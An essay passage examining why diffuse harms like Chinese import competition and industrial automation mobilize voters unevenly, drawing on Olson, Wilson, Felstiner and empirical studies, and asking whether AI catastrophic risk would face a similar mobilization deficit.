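# Why diffuse technological harms rarely mobilize voters, and whether AI catastrophic risk is different

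## Diffuse harms and what it takes to mobilize against them

In the first two decades of this century, large numbers of American factory workers lost their jobs because of the China shock, the surge of Chinese imports after 2001, and the spread of industrial robots. Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023), in *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US*, found that imports and robots lowered household incomes by comparable amounts in the places they affected, but turnout at presidential elections fell only in the places affected by robots and held steady in those affected by imports. Regions exposed to imports also became more likely to elect politicians from the right wing of the Republican Party, according to an essay carried by WITA, a Washington trade-policy association, but no comparable movement formed against robots.

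One explanation is that people act politically on a harm when they can name someone to blame for it and believe someone could fix it. In a survey experiment by Chugunova and colleagues, respondents rated layoffs from automation as just as important as the other layoffs they were asked about, but saw them as more inevitable and thought the federal government was less able to deal with them. If this explanation is right, it should also apply to future dangers such as AI catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes mass death or an irreversible loss of human control, either because people misuse it or because it acts against human intentions.

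### Four things "diffuse" can mean

The term "diffuse" covers at least four properties of a harm, each of which hinders political action in a different way. Writers on public apathy often use the term without distinguishing among them.

A harm may have many victims who each lose little. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) pointed out that consumers are as numerous as any group in society but have no organization to match that of monopolistic producers. A shopper who overpays by ten dollars a year because manufacturers fixed a price may know exactly who did it, but ten dollars is too little to justify spending a Saturday organizing against them.

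The cause of a harm may be obscure. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) describes shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation and long took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years on the job. Their loss was severe and they knew who employed them, but they did not realize that they had a disease or that the insulation had caused it.

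A harm may have no clear culprit even when its cause is well understood. Climate change is the usual example. *The Social Life of Blame in the Anthropocene* (Rudiak-Gould, 2015) reviewed cases from around the world and found that climate change can lead people to blame everyone, blame no one, single out a few offenders, or divide the blame into shares.

A harm may also be delayed or only probable. Felstiner and colleagues imagine a population exposed to a dose of radiation that will give 30 percent of them cancer. On the day of the exposure nobody is ill, and no one can tell who will be. Anyone organizing these people would be asking them to act on a raised chance of injury.

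Real cases combine some of these properties, but seldom all four. A robot that replaces a welder inflicts a large, immediate loss on a particular person. The difficulty is mostly in deciding whom to blame, because the employer bought the machine, another company built it, and rivals with cheaper products made it hard for the employer to refuse. A wave of imports does much the same injury, but people can blame a foreign country. The losses are large in both cases, so small losses spread over many people cannot explain the difference between them.

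### Why large groups stay unorganized

Olson's explanation of why victims stay politically silent is the best known, but it covers only harms with many victims. He argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not voluntarily work for a common goal, even when all of them would gain from it and agree on how to achieve it. Before Olson, social scientists commonly assumed that people with a common interest would act together to advance it, much as one person pursues a personal interest.

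Suppose a new rule takes $10 from each of a million people and gives $2 million to each of five firms. The losses and gains both total $10 million, but the losers outnumber the winners by 200,000 to one. If a campaign for repeal would cost $100,000, the losers could fund it by giving ten cents each, and repeal would leave each of them $9.90 better off. But each contribution is only a millionth of the budget. Someone who gives nothing still recovers the $10 if the others contribute, and someone who gives when the others don't has wasted the ten cents.

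A self-interested person gains by helping only if *p* × *B* > *c*, where *p* is the amount by which the help raises the chance of success, *B* is what that person stands to recover, and *c* is the cost of helping. If *B* is 10 dollars and *c* is one dollar (a stamp and a few minutes), a letter to a legislator would have to raise the chance of repeal by more than ten percentage points. Nobody in a crowd of a million has that much influence. If each person's loss were 10,000 dollars, the threshold would fall to one in ten thousand, which is still more than most letter writers could honestly claim.

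Any one of the firms, by contrast, could pay for a 100,000-dollar counter-campaign alone and keep 1.9 million. Olson calls this a "privileged" group, because at least one member gains enough to bear the whole cost. If the lobbying cost 3 million, no firm would pay for it alone, but the five could pay 600,000 dollars each and keep 1.4 million. The other four would notice at once if one held back. This is an "intermediate" group, which may or may not manage to cooperate. The million losers are a "latent" group, in which nobody notices whether any given member helps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that clean air has the same structure, because when one person pollutes less, nobody can tell the difference, including that person.

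Organizing a large group is also expensive. Mailing one letter to each of the million losers at 50 cents apiece would cost $500,000, five times the budget of the campaign the letters were meant to fund. Olson argued that large groups overcome this problem through "selective incentives", which are rewards only for people who contribute or penalties only for people who don't. A union that can require membership is one example. Olson concluded that the lobbying strength of large organizations is mostly a by-product of other things they do for or to their members.

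Olson's own text identifies two limits to this argument. First, the theory is much weaker for voting than for donating or organizing, because voting and signing petitions take so little effort that many people ignore it. Olson borrows Samuel Johnson's remark about the English and their exiled Stuart kings, that people would not give twenty shillings to bring the family back, but if a mere vote could do it, "there would be twenty to one." Olson even allows that the older view, that groups pursue their interests, could be correct if one looked only at voting. Second, Olson thought the theory not particularly useful for studying philanthropic and religious groups, and a campaign against a danger to all of humanity may recruit members more like a church than a farm lobby.

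The free-rider problem cannot explain the contrast between imports and robots either. Each change hurt a large latent group of workers, the two groups' losses were comparable, and voting took the same few minutes for both.

### Who would pay for the remedy

James Q. Wilson, a political scientist at Harvard, shifted attention from the group to the policy. He asked who would bear the costs of a proposed measure, who would enjoy its benefits, and whether each set of people was narrow or wide. He introduced this scheme in the book *Political Organizations* and set it out more fully in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), according to a Contemporary Thinkers web page also titled *The Politics of Regulation*. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of the 1980 book, lists the four resulting kinds of politics. The examples in the table come from *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, a page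 on Stanford University's website.

| Costs fall on | Benefits go to | Wilson's term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | Welfare increases |
| Few | Few | Interest group politics | Telecommunications |
| Many | Few | Client politics | River and harbor works |
| Few | Many | Entrepreneurial politics | Closing loopholes |

The rule that moved 10 dollars from each of a million people is client politics. Repealing it would be entrepreneurial politics, as would most measures against a diffuse harm caused by a small group. Such measures sometimes pass, although Olson's logic implies that they almost never should. Wilson's term suggests that they pass when someone takes up the cause of people who have not organized. Ralph Nader's campaign for safer cars in the 1960s is the standard American case. Such an entrepreneur may get fame, votes or a career from the campaign,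 a private reason to act that the people harmed do not have.

The scheme is hard to apply to a danger that has yet to arrive. DeLong relays an objection from the legal scholar Peter Schuck that in many situations nobody knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed. A law to slow the development of AI might impose its costs on a handful of companies, or on everyone who would have gained from cheaper medicine. It might save a great many lives or have no benefit at all. Opponents and supporters will put the same bill in different rows of the table, and much of their disagreement will be about which row is right.

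Wilson's categories also apply only after someone has decided that a misfortune calls for a change in policy. When comparing them with a rival scheme by the political scientist Theodore Lowi, Gustavsson (1980) observed in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* that Wilson's categories sort policy changes.

### From misfortune to grievance

Felstiner and colleagues studied that earlier stage. Writing about law, they asked why so few injuries end in a dispute of any kind. Their article became one of the most cited in the field, according to *Naming, blaming, claiming* (Olesen and Hammerslev, 2021), an interview with the three of them forty years later.

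They divide the path into steps. Naming is coming to see an experience as injurious, as the shipyard workers did when they stopped regarding breathlessness as part of the trade. Blaming turns the injury into a grievance by attributing it to the fault of a person or institution, as when a worker holds the employer or the maker of the insulation responsible. Claiming is telling the party at fault about the grievance and asking for a remedy. A dispute begins if that party refuses all or part of the claim, or delays in a way the claimant takes for resistance.

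Most injuries never become disputes, because people do not notice them, notice them but blame no one, or complain to friends but never to the party they hold responsible. Felstiner and colleagues suspect that the critical step may be naming, when people first recognize an injury, and that the amount of conflict in a society depends more on this step than on anything people decide afterwards. They add that those responsible may manipulate the information people need to recognize an injury.

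Their definition of blaming has two parts that are easily confused. An injured person with a grievance feels wronged by someone and also believes that something might be done about it, however improbable that is in practice. A complaint about the weather, or perhaps about inflation, lacks the feeling of being wronged by someone. It helps to distinguish blame attribution from remediability (the belief that government or someone else could prevent or repair a harm), because one can exist without the other. A laid-off worker may blame the company that bought the robots and still think that no government could have stopped it.

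The sequence needs one adjustment to apply to politics. A legal claim goes to the wrongdoer, but a political claim usually goes to a government, which may have had no part in the injury. A political claim can therefore fail because people doubt the government, as well as because they doubt who was at fault.

In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (Political Science Quarterly, 1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone argued that a bad condition becomes a political problem when people come to see it as the result of human action, and that advocates try to bring this about by telling stories about causes. Stone sorted these stories by whether anyone acted on purpose and whether anyone meant the result. Hurricanes have accidental causes, since no one acted and no one meant the harm. Intentional causes are at the other end, and the textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories*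 gives the example of companies that chose higher profits over controlling their pollution. Between these are inadvertent causes, in which people act deliberately but do harm without meaning to, and mechanical causes, in which a machine or a routine carries out harm that someone designed.

Coverage of measles moved through three of the four categories while the disease stayed the same. *Measles, Media and Memory* follows that coverage in two newspapers. Just after the vaccine appeared, journalists treated measles as an accident of nature that people could now avoid. Later they wrote about parents who did not understand the value of vaccination and officials who cut budgets without realizing that disease would spread. In the last phase they wrote about individuals who deliberately spread or believed misinformation. Here the remedy came before the blame. Once a vaccine existed, each further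 outbreak needed an explanation, and journalists soon explained outbreaks by what people had done or failed to do.

Some experimental evidence suggests that such stories affect willingness to act. *Participatory Research to Build Narrative Power*, a 2026 experiment with roughly 1,600 participants, gave people different accounts of what is wrong with American health care. Those who read an account stressing unaffordability blamed patients less than the control group did (an average of 2.05, compared with 2.33). Those who read what the researchers call the dominant narrative reported weaker intentions than the control group to take part in social justice activities. An account stressing the system's complexity, which the researchers had written to challenge the dominant one, also seemed to weaken intentions, though that result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.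 The experiment measured stated intentions after one reading, not whether people went on to march or vote. The complexity result is still suggestive, because people most often hear harms from technology described as complex.

### Opinion, mobilization and policy

Mobilization means acting politically on a grievance by voting, donating, petitioning, protesting or organizing. Holding an opinion does not count. A large majority may want something but, like Johnson's Englishmen, be unwilling to give twenty shillings for it. People can also contribute to a cause without supporting it. A worker who pays union dues because the job requires it helps fund the union's lobbying, even if the worker disagrees with its causes.

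Policy success is also distinct from mobilization. In February 2003 millions of people marched against the invasion of Iraq, but it began the following month. Laws also pass without public pressure, as client politics regularly shows. Policy can even run against the public story. *Measles, Media and Memory* notes that while newspapers came to blame measles on individuals, the federal government took on more of the work of providing and overseeing vaccines. A poll showing worry about a danger is therefore weak evidence that people have mobilized, and a new law is not much better.

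### The argument, and what would count against it

The ideas above combine into an argument about AI.

1. People mobilize against a harm when they notice it, blame someone for it, think it remediable, rank it high among their concerns, and have organizations through which to act.
2. Diffuse technological harms usually fail one or more of these conditions.
3. AI catastrophic risk resembles those harms.
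4. So AI catastrophic risk faces a mobilization deficit: it draws less mobilization than other harms of similar size.

On a strict reading of premise 1, every condition is necessary, so a single movement that arose without one of them would refute it. That standard is probably too strict for any claim about politics. The weaker reading, on which each missing condition reduces mobilization, is more plausible but harder to test. Evidence against it would include heavy mobilization by people who blamed nobody or thought the harm could not be repaired, or a series of harms that met all five conditions and drew no response. Mistaken blame would not be evidence against it, because people who blame the wrong party can still organize against that party. The evidence on blame has to come from somewhere other than the protests, because inferring blame from protest assumes the link being tested. Surveys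 are the obvious source, but asking people about an injury may lead them to notice it, a problem Felstiner and colleagues saw in their own field.

Premise 2 is a claim about frequency, so it would take several counterexamples to seriously weaken it. Pollution and nuclear power are the places to look for them, because both gave rise to large movements. But the historical record overrepresents harms that people organized against, because movements leave archives and attract historians. Olson remarked that groups that never organized are the type "about which least is known." A list of famous campaigns will therefore make diffuse harms look easier to mobilize against than they are.

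For the conclusion to follow, AI catastrophic risk must fail the same conditions that the earlier harms failed, so premise 3 needs more than a general resemblance. The match on the four properties is uneven. The harm is only probable, and people disagree about how it would come about, but the loss to each victim would be large. The culprit would also be identifiable in some scenarios, because the most capable systems are built by a few companies that anyone can name, although in a case of misuse the culprit might be unknown to the public. Evidence that the public already holds those companies responsible, and thinks that governments could restrain them, would weaken the premise considerably.

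The phrase "similar size" in the conclusion is a problem because the size of the risk depends on how likely people think it is. If there is a 1 percent chance that AI kills all of the roughly 340 million people in the United States, the expected toll is 3.4 million deaths, but if the chance is one in ten million, it is 34. Almost any amount of activism is too little by the first estimate, while a few small protests might be too much by the second. A fairer comparison would take dangers that the public rates as about equally serious and count how many people vote, give money or march over each, leaving out those who turn up because of their electricity bills or jobs. If AI catastrophic risk drew as much action as the other dangers, there would be no deficit and at least one of the premises would have to be rejected.

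## Trade shocks: job losses blamed on a foreign country

Chinese imports should be an easy case for the argument. Workers noticed the layoffs, could blame a foreign country, and knew that tariffs were an obvious remedy. The change was also fast. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8 percent in 2000 to 15.1 percent in 2010, according to *Importing Political Polarization* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020), a study of how competition from Chinese imports affected American elections. People in the affected places did react politically, but it is much harder to show that they reacted because the culprit was foreign.

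### Isolating the China shock

Economists compare local labor markets by the industries each one had before most of the imports arrived. Simply comparing factory towns with other places would prove little, because the two also differ in income, schooling, race and past voting. The usual unit is the commuting zone, a cluster of counties within which people travel to work. The shock to a zone is the sum of *s* × *m* over all its industries, where *s* is the share of the zone's workers initially employed in an industry, and *m* is the growth in American imports from China in that industry, divided by the initial size of the American market for its products.

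Suppose 5 percent of a town's workers make furniture, and Chinese furniture imports grow by an amount equal to 20 percent of the American furniture market. Furniture then adds one percentage point to the town's shock. In a town where 5 percent of workers make cement, and cement imports grow by only 1 percent of the market, cement adds 0.05 points. The average shock between 2002 and 2010 was 0.71 points.

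Imports can also rise because American demand rises. In a housing boom, Americans buy more furniture from both China and North Carolina, so a furniture town may be hiring while imports climb, and the harm from imports will look smaller than it was. Autor and colleagues therefore predicted the growth of imports in each industry from China's sales of the same goods to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. If sales of Chinese furniture were rising in all of them at once, the likely cause was that Chinese factories had become more competitive. The economists also held constant the share of local workers in manufacturing, so they were mostly comparing areas that relied on manufacturing to a similar degree but made different goods.

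This method cannot remove the effect of a cause that all rich countries shared. If furniture makers in all of them were losing ground for some other reason, the calculation would wrongly attribute part of that decline to China. The method also compares places only with one another, so it cannot show how imports changed the politics of the country as a whole.

### More Republican seats, but hardly more Republican votes

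Autor and colleagues compared a congressional district at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th. Between 2002 and 2010, the chance of electing a Republican rose by 11.8 percentage points more in the more exposed district. Turnout among registered voters, which averaged 46.7 percent in 2002, rose by 2.6 points more. Campaign contributions grew by about 18 percent more. The extra money came from donors on the left and the right, with no clear change among moderates.

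Turnout and donations both count as mobilization, but the turnout result is better evidence because it is more precise and some of the donors may have lived outside the district. It also goes further than Chugunova and colleagues' finding that turnout held steady in places exposed to imports, though they studied presidential elections and this result is for congressional elections.

The estimated effect on the Republican vote share is slightly negative, but so imprecise that the true effect could be a few points in either direction. The economists suggest that Republicans gained votes in competitive districts, where a few points can decide a seat, and lost them in districts that were safe for either party, though these estimates are also imprecise.

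The timing also complicates the link between imports and votes. Most of the import surge was over by 2008, but exposure to it had little effect on Republican wins in any election up to then. The gains appeared in the 2010 midterms, which brought many Tea Party Republicans into Congress, and lasted through 2016. Viewing habits changed sooner, with about four-fifths of the long-run shift toward Fox News in exposed areas complete by 2008. Autor and colleagues call their evidence for a political realignment "strong though not definitive".

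### Brexit and western Europe

The same approach gives similar results in Britain. *Global Competition and Brexit* (Colantone and Stanig, 2018) found that support for leaving the European Union was systematically higher in regions hit harder by Chinese imports. A VoxEU column puts the import shock in Leicester at more than twelve times that in Camden and the City of London. Good Authority's *Two weeks ago today, Britain voted to leave the European Union* compares Merseyside, which voted 49 percent for Leave, with the region made up of Herefordshire, Worcestershire and Warwickshire, which voted 57 percent. It attributes at least three points of the eight-point gap to the difference in imports.

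In survey data, Colantone and Stanig found that individuals seem to have responded to the state of their region whether or not they had suffered themselves. They also found a similar result in western Europe more broadly, where regions with more Chinese competition gave more support to nationalist parties.

Leaving the EU would let Britain set its own tariffs, but it was an indirect answer to Chinese competition. In a 2016 version of the study, Colantone and Stanig reported that attitudes to immigration were more closely related to the import shock than to the number of immigrants in a region. This looks like redirected backlash, political anger caused by one thing and aimed at another. Mistaken blame is compatible with the argument, but this result weakens the idea that imports caused a backlash because people correctly blamed China.

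*Not so far east* tests that idea more directly. It replicates the Brexit result, then adds imports from central and eastern Europe and finds that these had a larger effect than Chinese imports. If voters had simply been reacting to lost jobs, the origin of the goods should not have mattered. Most of those countries had recently joined the EU, however, so the referendum on EU membership gave voters a way to act against competition from them, but little way to act against competition from China. The paper cautiously concludes that the public can, to some extent, tell sources of trade apart.

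### Comparing imports with other causes of loss

*Costly Jobs* (Margalit, 2011) comes close to testing whether voters react differently to similar job losses with different causes. It matched all 22,287 applications for federal trade-adjustment compensation between 1996 and 2004, covering about 2.1 million workers, with layoffs and votes by county. Voters turned against the sitting president more sharply when local jobs were lost to foreign competition, and especially when employers moved them abroad, than when jobs disappeared for other reasons.

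This is good evidence that the cause of a job loss affects how people vote, although layoffs from trade may have differed from other layoffs in other ways, such as being part of whole-plant closures. Voters also punished an American president rather than a foreign country. Blaming a foreign country may be politically useful mainly because it suggests that someone at home should have prevented the job losses.

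Margalit also found that between 2000 and 2004 the president lost less support over trade-related layoffs in areas where the government had certified more of the affected workers for retraining and income support. Certification amounts to an official finding that trade contributed to the layoff, so the backlash was smaller even though these workers had particularly clear confirmation of the cause. If the aid explains this, the belief that a remedy exists may move people to act mostly before they receive it.

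Some of the electoral response to trade does not depend on having an adversary. Jensen, Quinn and Weymouth found in *Winners and Losers in International Trade* that rising imports were associated with fewer votes for the incumbent president's party and rising exports with more. Voters who reward a government when exports grow are not mobilizing against anyone. They may be judging it on the economy, as voters commonly do.

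In an earlier draft of the American study, the same economists compared imports with two other shocks, the collapse in local house prices after 2006 and a general fall in demand for labor. They predicted the fall in labor demand from national employment trends in each area's industries, so it included the effects of technology. The table shows how many percentage points more a badly hit place (75th percentile) moved toward electing a conservative Republican between 2002 and 2010 than a lightly hit one (25th).

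| Shock | Seats Democrats held in 2002 | Seats Republicans held in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese imports | +14.9 | +16.0 |
| Fall in house prices | +0.4 | +10.9 |
| General fall in labor demand | −3.8 | +3.4 |

Imports stand out from the other shocks only in seats Democrats held. In Republican seats, falling house prices also helped conservatives. That estimate is statistically stronger than either of the import estimates, which miss the 5 percent significance threshold. The economists also scored representatives by their votes in Congress, on a scale from −100 (most liberal) to 100 (most conservative). In Republican seats, all three shocks moved the score to the right by similar amounts, 5.8 to 6.6 points.

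So economic losses could push Republican districts to the right even without a foreign country to blame. Having one to blame may also have helped win over districts that Democrats held, where the other two shocks had no such effect. That difference would be important, but the estimates are noisy and come from one decade.

### Votes for protection in Congress

A 2015 study by James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall, summarized by Autor and colleagues, found that import competition made members of Congress more likely to support protectionist bills. The increase was the same in safe Democratic and safe Republican districts, and about twice as large in competitive ones, where members had most to fear from voters. The study found no systematic change in how these members voted on other bills. A shift limited to trade is what we would expect if voters were angry about imports in particular and not about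 the economy in general.

Other researchers found that members from harder-hit districts were also more likely to back foreign-policy measures rebuking China. This finding fits the argument better than the election results do, because it connects the harm to both the supposed culprit and the remedy. General discontent would more likely also have affected votes on taxes, welfare or unemployment benefits.

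This evidence is still about legislators, who may have been responding to local manufacturers or unions as much as to voters. Feigenbaum and Hall found that, through the 2008 election, incumbents in exposed districts were no more likely than others to lose their seats, and their vote shares were no lower. Their votes on trade may have protected them, or few people may have been voting on the issue yet.

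### Tariffs that won votes without restoring jobs

In 2018 and 2019, the first Trump administration raised average tariffs on Chinese goods from 3.1 to 21.0 percent, and China raised tariffs on American goods from 8.0 to 21.8 percent. *Help for the Heartland* (Autor, Beck and colleagues, 2026) tracks employment through 2023 and presidential votes through 2024. It makes the same kind of local comparison as the earlier work, but with tariffs in place of imports.

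The tariffs did not noticeably raise employment in the places they protected. Together, American tariffs, foreign retaliation and government subsidies to farmers raised the employment rate in the average zone by an estimated 0.06 percentage points. Protected industries sold more, but at least half of the increase came from higher prices, and firms raised their spending on machinery much more than they raised their payrolls.

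Donald Trump gained votes anyway. The authors estimate that protection raised his share of the two-party vote by an average of 0.81 percentage points, and that retaliation hardly reduced the gain. They calculate that without the trade war, Trump would have lost Wisconsin and Michigan in 2024 but still won the presidency by carrying Pennsylvania by about 4,000 votes.

Survey evidence does not support the explanation that voters believed the tariffs had made them better off. People in protected areas were no more likely than others to report that their household income had improved. In an August 2019 poll cited in the study, 80 percent of Republican voters backed the tariffs and 86 percent thought it necessary to confront China over trade, although 60 percent accepted that American consumers were paying for the tariffs. Autor and colleagues infer that many voters valued the confrontation itself.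 In a 2024 version of the study, they connected the result to "expressive" views of politics, in which people vote to show where they stand as well as to get something in return.

The authors also stress that the Republican gain was larger in places that had suffered most from Chinese competition in the 2000s, at 1.07 points compared with 0.46 elsewhere. They interpret this as voters rewarding Trump for standing up to an old adversary. But those places also received more protection, with an average tariff exposure of 0.075 on the study's index, compared with 0.032 elsewhere. Both the protection and the vote gain were about 2.3 times as large, so voters there responded about as strongly to each unit of protection as voters elsewhere. The result shows that tariffs can win votes without creating jobs, but it is weak evidence that past harm made people more eager to punish China.

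Evidence from early in the trade war suggests less political benefit from tariffs. By September 2018 the new duties covered more than 12 percent of American imports, and other countries had retaliated against American exports, especially farm products. Blanchard, Bown and Chor (2024) found that this retaliation contributed to Republican losses in the midterm elections that November. The later study covers more of the tariffs and uses finer industry data, both of which weaken the estimated effect of retaliation. Even so, the two results together suggest that the political reward was not automatic and that concrete losses could outweigh it for a while.

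The tariff results make it less clear how much mobilization depends on whether the harm can be remedied. People supported tariffs even though many of them thought tariffs were costly, and the tariffs did not bring jobs back. A politician visibly fighting the culprit may be enough to mobilize voters, even if the harm remains.

### Rival explanations

Another reason trade had such political force, Autor and colleagues suggest, is that its damage was concentrated. Chinese competition hurt particular factory towns, and especially less-educated men, while new technology also affected office workers in wealthy cities. When a town's main employer closes, everyone there knows, and the laid-off workers already know one another. That should make organizing easier, whoever is to blame.

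Local comparisons have trouble separating the effect of concentrated losses from the effect of having a foreign country to blame, because the China shock involved both. Margalit's finding supports the blame explanation, since it compares local job losses with other local job losses. The house-price results support the concentration explanation, at least in Republican districts. A better test would be a shock that hit manufacturing towns just as hard but couldn't be blamed on a foreign country, which is why industrial robots are a useful comparison.

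Politicians may also have led voters to blame a foreign country. In 2016 both Trump and Bernie Sanders campaigned against trade, and candidates of both parties named China as a main cause of the country's economic troubles. The delay before 2010 fits this explanation, because the job losses came years before the election results changed. In between, a new group of conservative candidates appeared, the kind of political entrepreneurs that Wilson thought unorganized groups need. After the North American Free Trade Agreement took effect in 1994, less-educated voters in regions exposed to Mexican competition likewise turned away from the Democrats. Autor and colleagues think these voters felt the party had abandoned them.

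Hostility to China predated the 2016 campaigns. During the 2010s, before the trade war began, news coverage of China was already more negative in the areas hit by the China shock. Candidates may have repeated what voters already believed, or voters may have learned it from earlier candidates and the press. Both may be true, and election returns cannot show which came first. A politician will do better blaming a culprit voters find believable.

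The political scientist Diana Mutz offers a third alternative in *Status Threat, Not Economic Hardship, Explains the 2016 Presidential Vote* (2018). She followed the same Americans from 2012 to 2016 and found that feeling closer to the Republican candidate on trade and China explained why people moved toward Trump, while personal financial setbacks did not. Mutz interprets this to mean that members of traditionally dominant groups, such as white Americans, Christians and men, feared losing their standing at home, and that people also feared the country was losing its standing abroad.

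The China shock results give this some support. Greater exposure to imports helped conservative Republicans in counties with a white majority and liberal Democrats in counties where white residents were a minority. Both kinds of county faced the same foreign competitor, so the competitor alone cannot explain the split. The split could reflect identity or competition between groups for shrinking public budgets, and Autor and colleagues say they cannot definitively separate the two explanations.

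Mutz's finding also reveals a weakness in most of this research. *Small Dollar Donations and Globalization* (Bisbee, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the theories are about individuals, but much of the evidence is about places. The vote in an exposed district may change because of people who kept their jobs. Researchers who followed individual voters through the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections found that people more exposed to trade-related layoffs became more protectionist, but that this had little or no bearing on how they voted, even in 2016.

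These results are evidence against the simple story that workers change their votes because they lost their own jobs to China. They are weaker evidence against blame as an explanation, because people can blame China for what happened to their town without having lost anything themselves, as the British surveys suggest. Mutz's data also can't rule out the influence of a visible adversary, because China was both blamed for the layoffs and a rival for national standing, and a vote against it could express either grievance. A survey experiment can separate the two by changing what people believe caused a layoff while keeping everything else the same, which elections never do.

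## Automation: similar job losses without a clear culprit

Industrial robots are programmable machines that do work such as welding, assembly and packaging. By 2015 the United States had about 1.7 of them for every thousand workers. They eliminated factory jobs, as Chinese imports did, but workers had no foreign country to blame for the losses. Americans in places with more robots voted less, which fits the expectation that such losses would provoke a weaker political reaction. But robots also seem to have moved votes toward Donald Trump in the United States and toward the radical right in western Europe, although politicians there talked far more about trade and immigration than about machines.

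### Robots lowered turnout and imports did not

Chugunova and colleagues studied both robots and imports by comparing local areas, as economists had already done for imports. They covered 722 commuting zones over two periods, 2000 to 2008 and 2008 to 2016, and measured exposure to robots by the number each industry added per worker. Because weakening unions might affect both how much firms automate and how much workers care about politics, the researchers predicted American robot adoption from adoption in the same industries in five European countries.

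They report most effects per standard deviation, a measure of how much exposure typically varies from place to place. One standard deviation more exposure to robots lowered annual household income by $571 per working-age adult. The same increase in exposure to imports lowered it by about $765, a statistically comparable amount.

A one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure cut turnout at presidential elections by about 0.5 percentage points. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 1 point, but in the results that is the effect on growth in the number of votes cast. A standard deviation is roughly half a robot per thousand workers, so one more robot per thousand workers lowered turnout by about 1 point. Imports had no detectable effect on presidential turnout. In elections to the House of Representatives, robots lowered growth in votes by 1.3 points and imports raised it by 1.8,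 though the import result meets only the loosest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance.

These findings compare places at a time when turnout was rising in most of the country. Between 2000 and 2016, presidential turnout rose by 5.0 points in the quarter of counties with the least exposure to robots relative to imports, and by 4.3 points in the quarter with the most. Despite the small gap, the researchers estimate that robots reduced the number of votes cast by about a million in each eight-year period.

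By their estimate, each additional robot per thousand workers reduced the number of voters by about 13, while earlier research had found that it reduced the number of jobs by about six. So some of the people who stopped voting must not have lost a job to a robot. Survey data suggest that workers in vulnerable occupations were among them. People whose background made them one standard deviation more likely to do automatable work were about 12 percentage points less likely to have voted in the last presidential election. This result is less secure than the county result because the researchers predicted each person's occupation from age, sex, schooling, childhood region and the father's job and education, and then controlled for age, sex, schooling and income. Much of the remaining variation is family background, and the children of manual workers may vote less for reasons unrelated to robots.

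The import and robot shocks differed in more than whether there was a foreign culprit. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to imports cut growth in manufacturing employment by about 5 points, compared with 1 point for robots, but robots also reduced employment outside manufacturing. Chugunova and colleagues doubt that this difference explains the turnout gap, because workers outside manufacturing would have to account for the whole drop in turnout. Their argument is a reasonable answer to the worry that the shocks hit different kinds of people, but it does not rule out that imports were easier to organize against because the workers they hurt were in the same few plants.

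### Who could have prevented the layoffs

To find out why the two shocks had different effects, the researchers ran an online experiment with 835 Americans in early 2021. Each participant read a newspaper-style article that attributed layoffs at a manufacturing plant to one of three causes: labor-saving technology, foreign competition (especially from China), or a restructuring with new management practices. The table shows the percentage of participants who gave each answer to questions about the layoffs.

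| Answer | Automation | Trade | Restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layoffs were inevitable | 49.5 | 30.3 | 36.8 |
| The federal government could have prevented them | 6 | 21 | 3 |
| The government should do nothing in response | 9 | 5 | 11 |
| Workers should look for a new job right away | 42 | 53 | 60 |
| Workers should first retrain for another occupation | 28 | 20 | 17 |

Participants could also say that the company's management, a union, a state government or some other organization might have prevented the layoffs. Subtracting the top two rows from 100 shows that about 45 percent chose one of these for automation and 49 percent for trade. So participants named someone closer to the workers than the federal government almost as often for automation as for trade. The big difference was in how many named the federal government, which Americans choose in the elections where robots lowered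 turnout.

This supports remediability more directly than blame, because the question was about who could have prevented the layoffs, not who was at fault. The researchers also found no difference in emotional reactions to the three kinds of job loss. If people had someone to resent for layoffs caused by trade but not for those caused by automation, their reactions should have differed.

To explain the link to voting, Chugunova and colleagues model the value of voting as *B* + *D*, where *B* is what a person expects to gain if the preferred candidate wins and *D* is the satisfaction of expressing support. Someone who thinks no government can do anything about automation has a smaller *B* and less reason to vote. A party that campaigns against imports may also raise *D* for its supporters. Consistent with this, the more conservative participants who read about trade were especially likely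 to say that the problem deserved political attention.

The experiment did not test the last step, from belief to abstention. Participants in all three groups rated voting as important, averaging 6.3 out of 7, but the researchers did not measure whether they went on to vote. Those who read about automation had not given up on politics, but they seem to have wanted help that they did not expect to get. Few of them wanted the government to do nothing, and they agreed more strongly than those who read about trade that politicians were neglecting the issue (5.36 compared with 5.06 out of 7).

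In the 2008 and 2016 presidential elections, campaigns spent $1.31 less per household on political television advertisements in areas with one standard deviation more exposure to robots. These areas saw about 89 more advertisements that mentioned jobs together with China and trade, but campaigns spent less there on advertisements about social security or about jobs without reference to trade. Exposure to imports had no such effects. The data had no category for automation, so they don't show how often candidates mentioned it.

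One interpretation is that politicians diverted voters' attention from technology to trade. Another is that campaigns spent less where they expected lower turnout. The trade advertisements may also have reflected a real local grievance. In their review of research on technology and political behavior, *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, Gallego and Kurer (2022) point out that more than 70 percent of the robots in the standard data are in the car industry. American car workers also faced competition from Mexico and Japan, but Chugunova and colleagues measured only imports from China.

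### Votes for Trump and for the European radical right

Besides lowering turnout, automation affected how people voted. In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) compared the Republican share of the vote in 2012 and 2016 across American counties. Trump improved more on Mitt Romney's share where industries had recently added more robots, even among counties with similar demographics, manufacturing employment and exposure to Chinese imports. In their preferred estimate, one more robot per thousand workers raised the Republican share by 1.3 percentage points.

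They then calculated how the election might have gone with fewer new robots. If the increase in robots since 2011 had been 10 percent smaller, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan. If it had been 95 percent smaller, she would also have won Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and the presidency by 278 electoral votes to 260. But she would have won Pennsylvania by only 0.01 percentage points, so if robots affected the vote slightly less than estimated, Trump would still have won.

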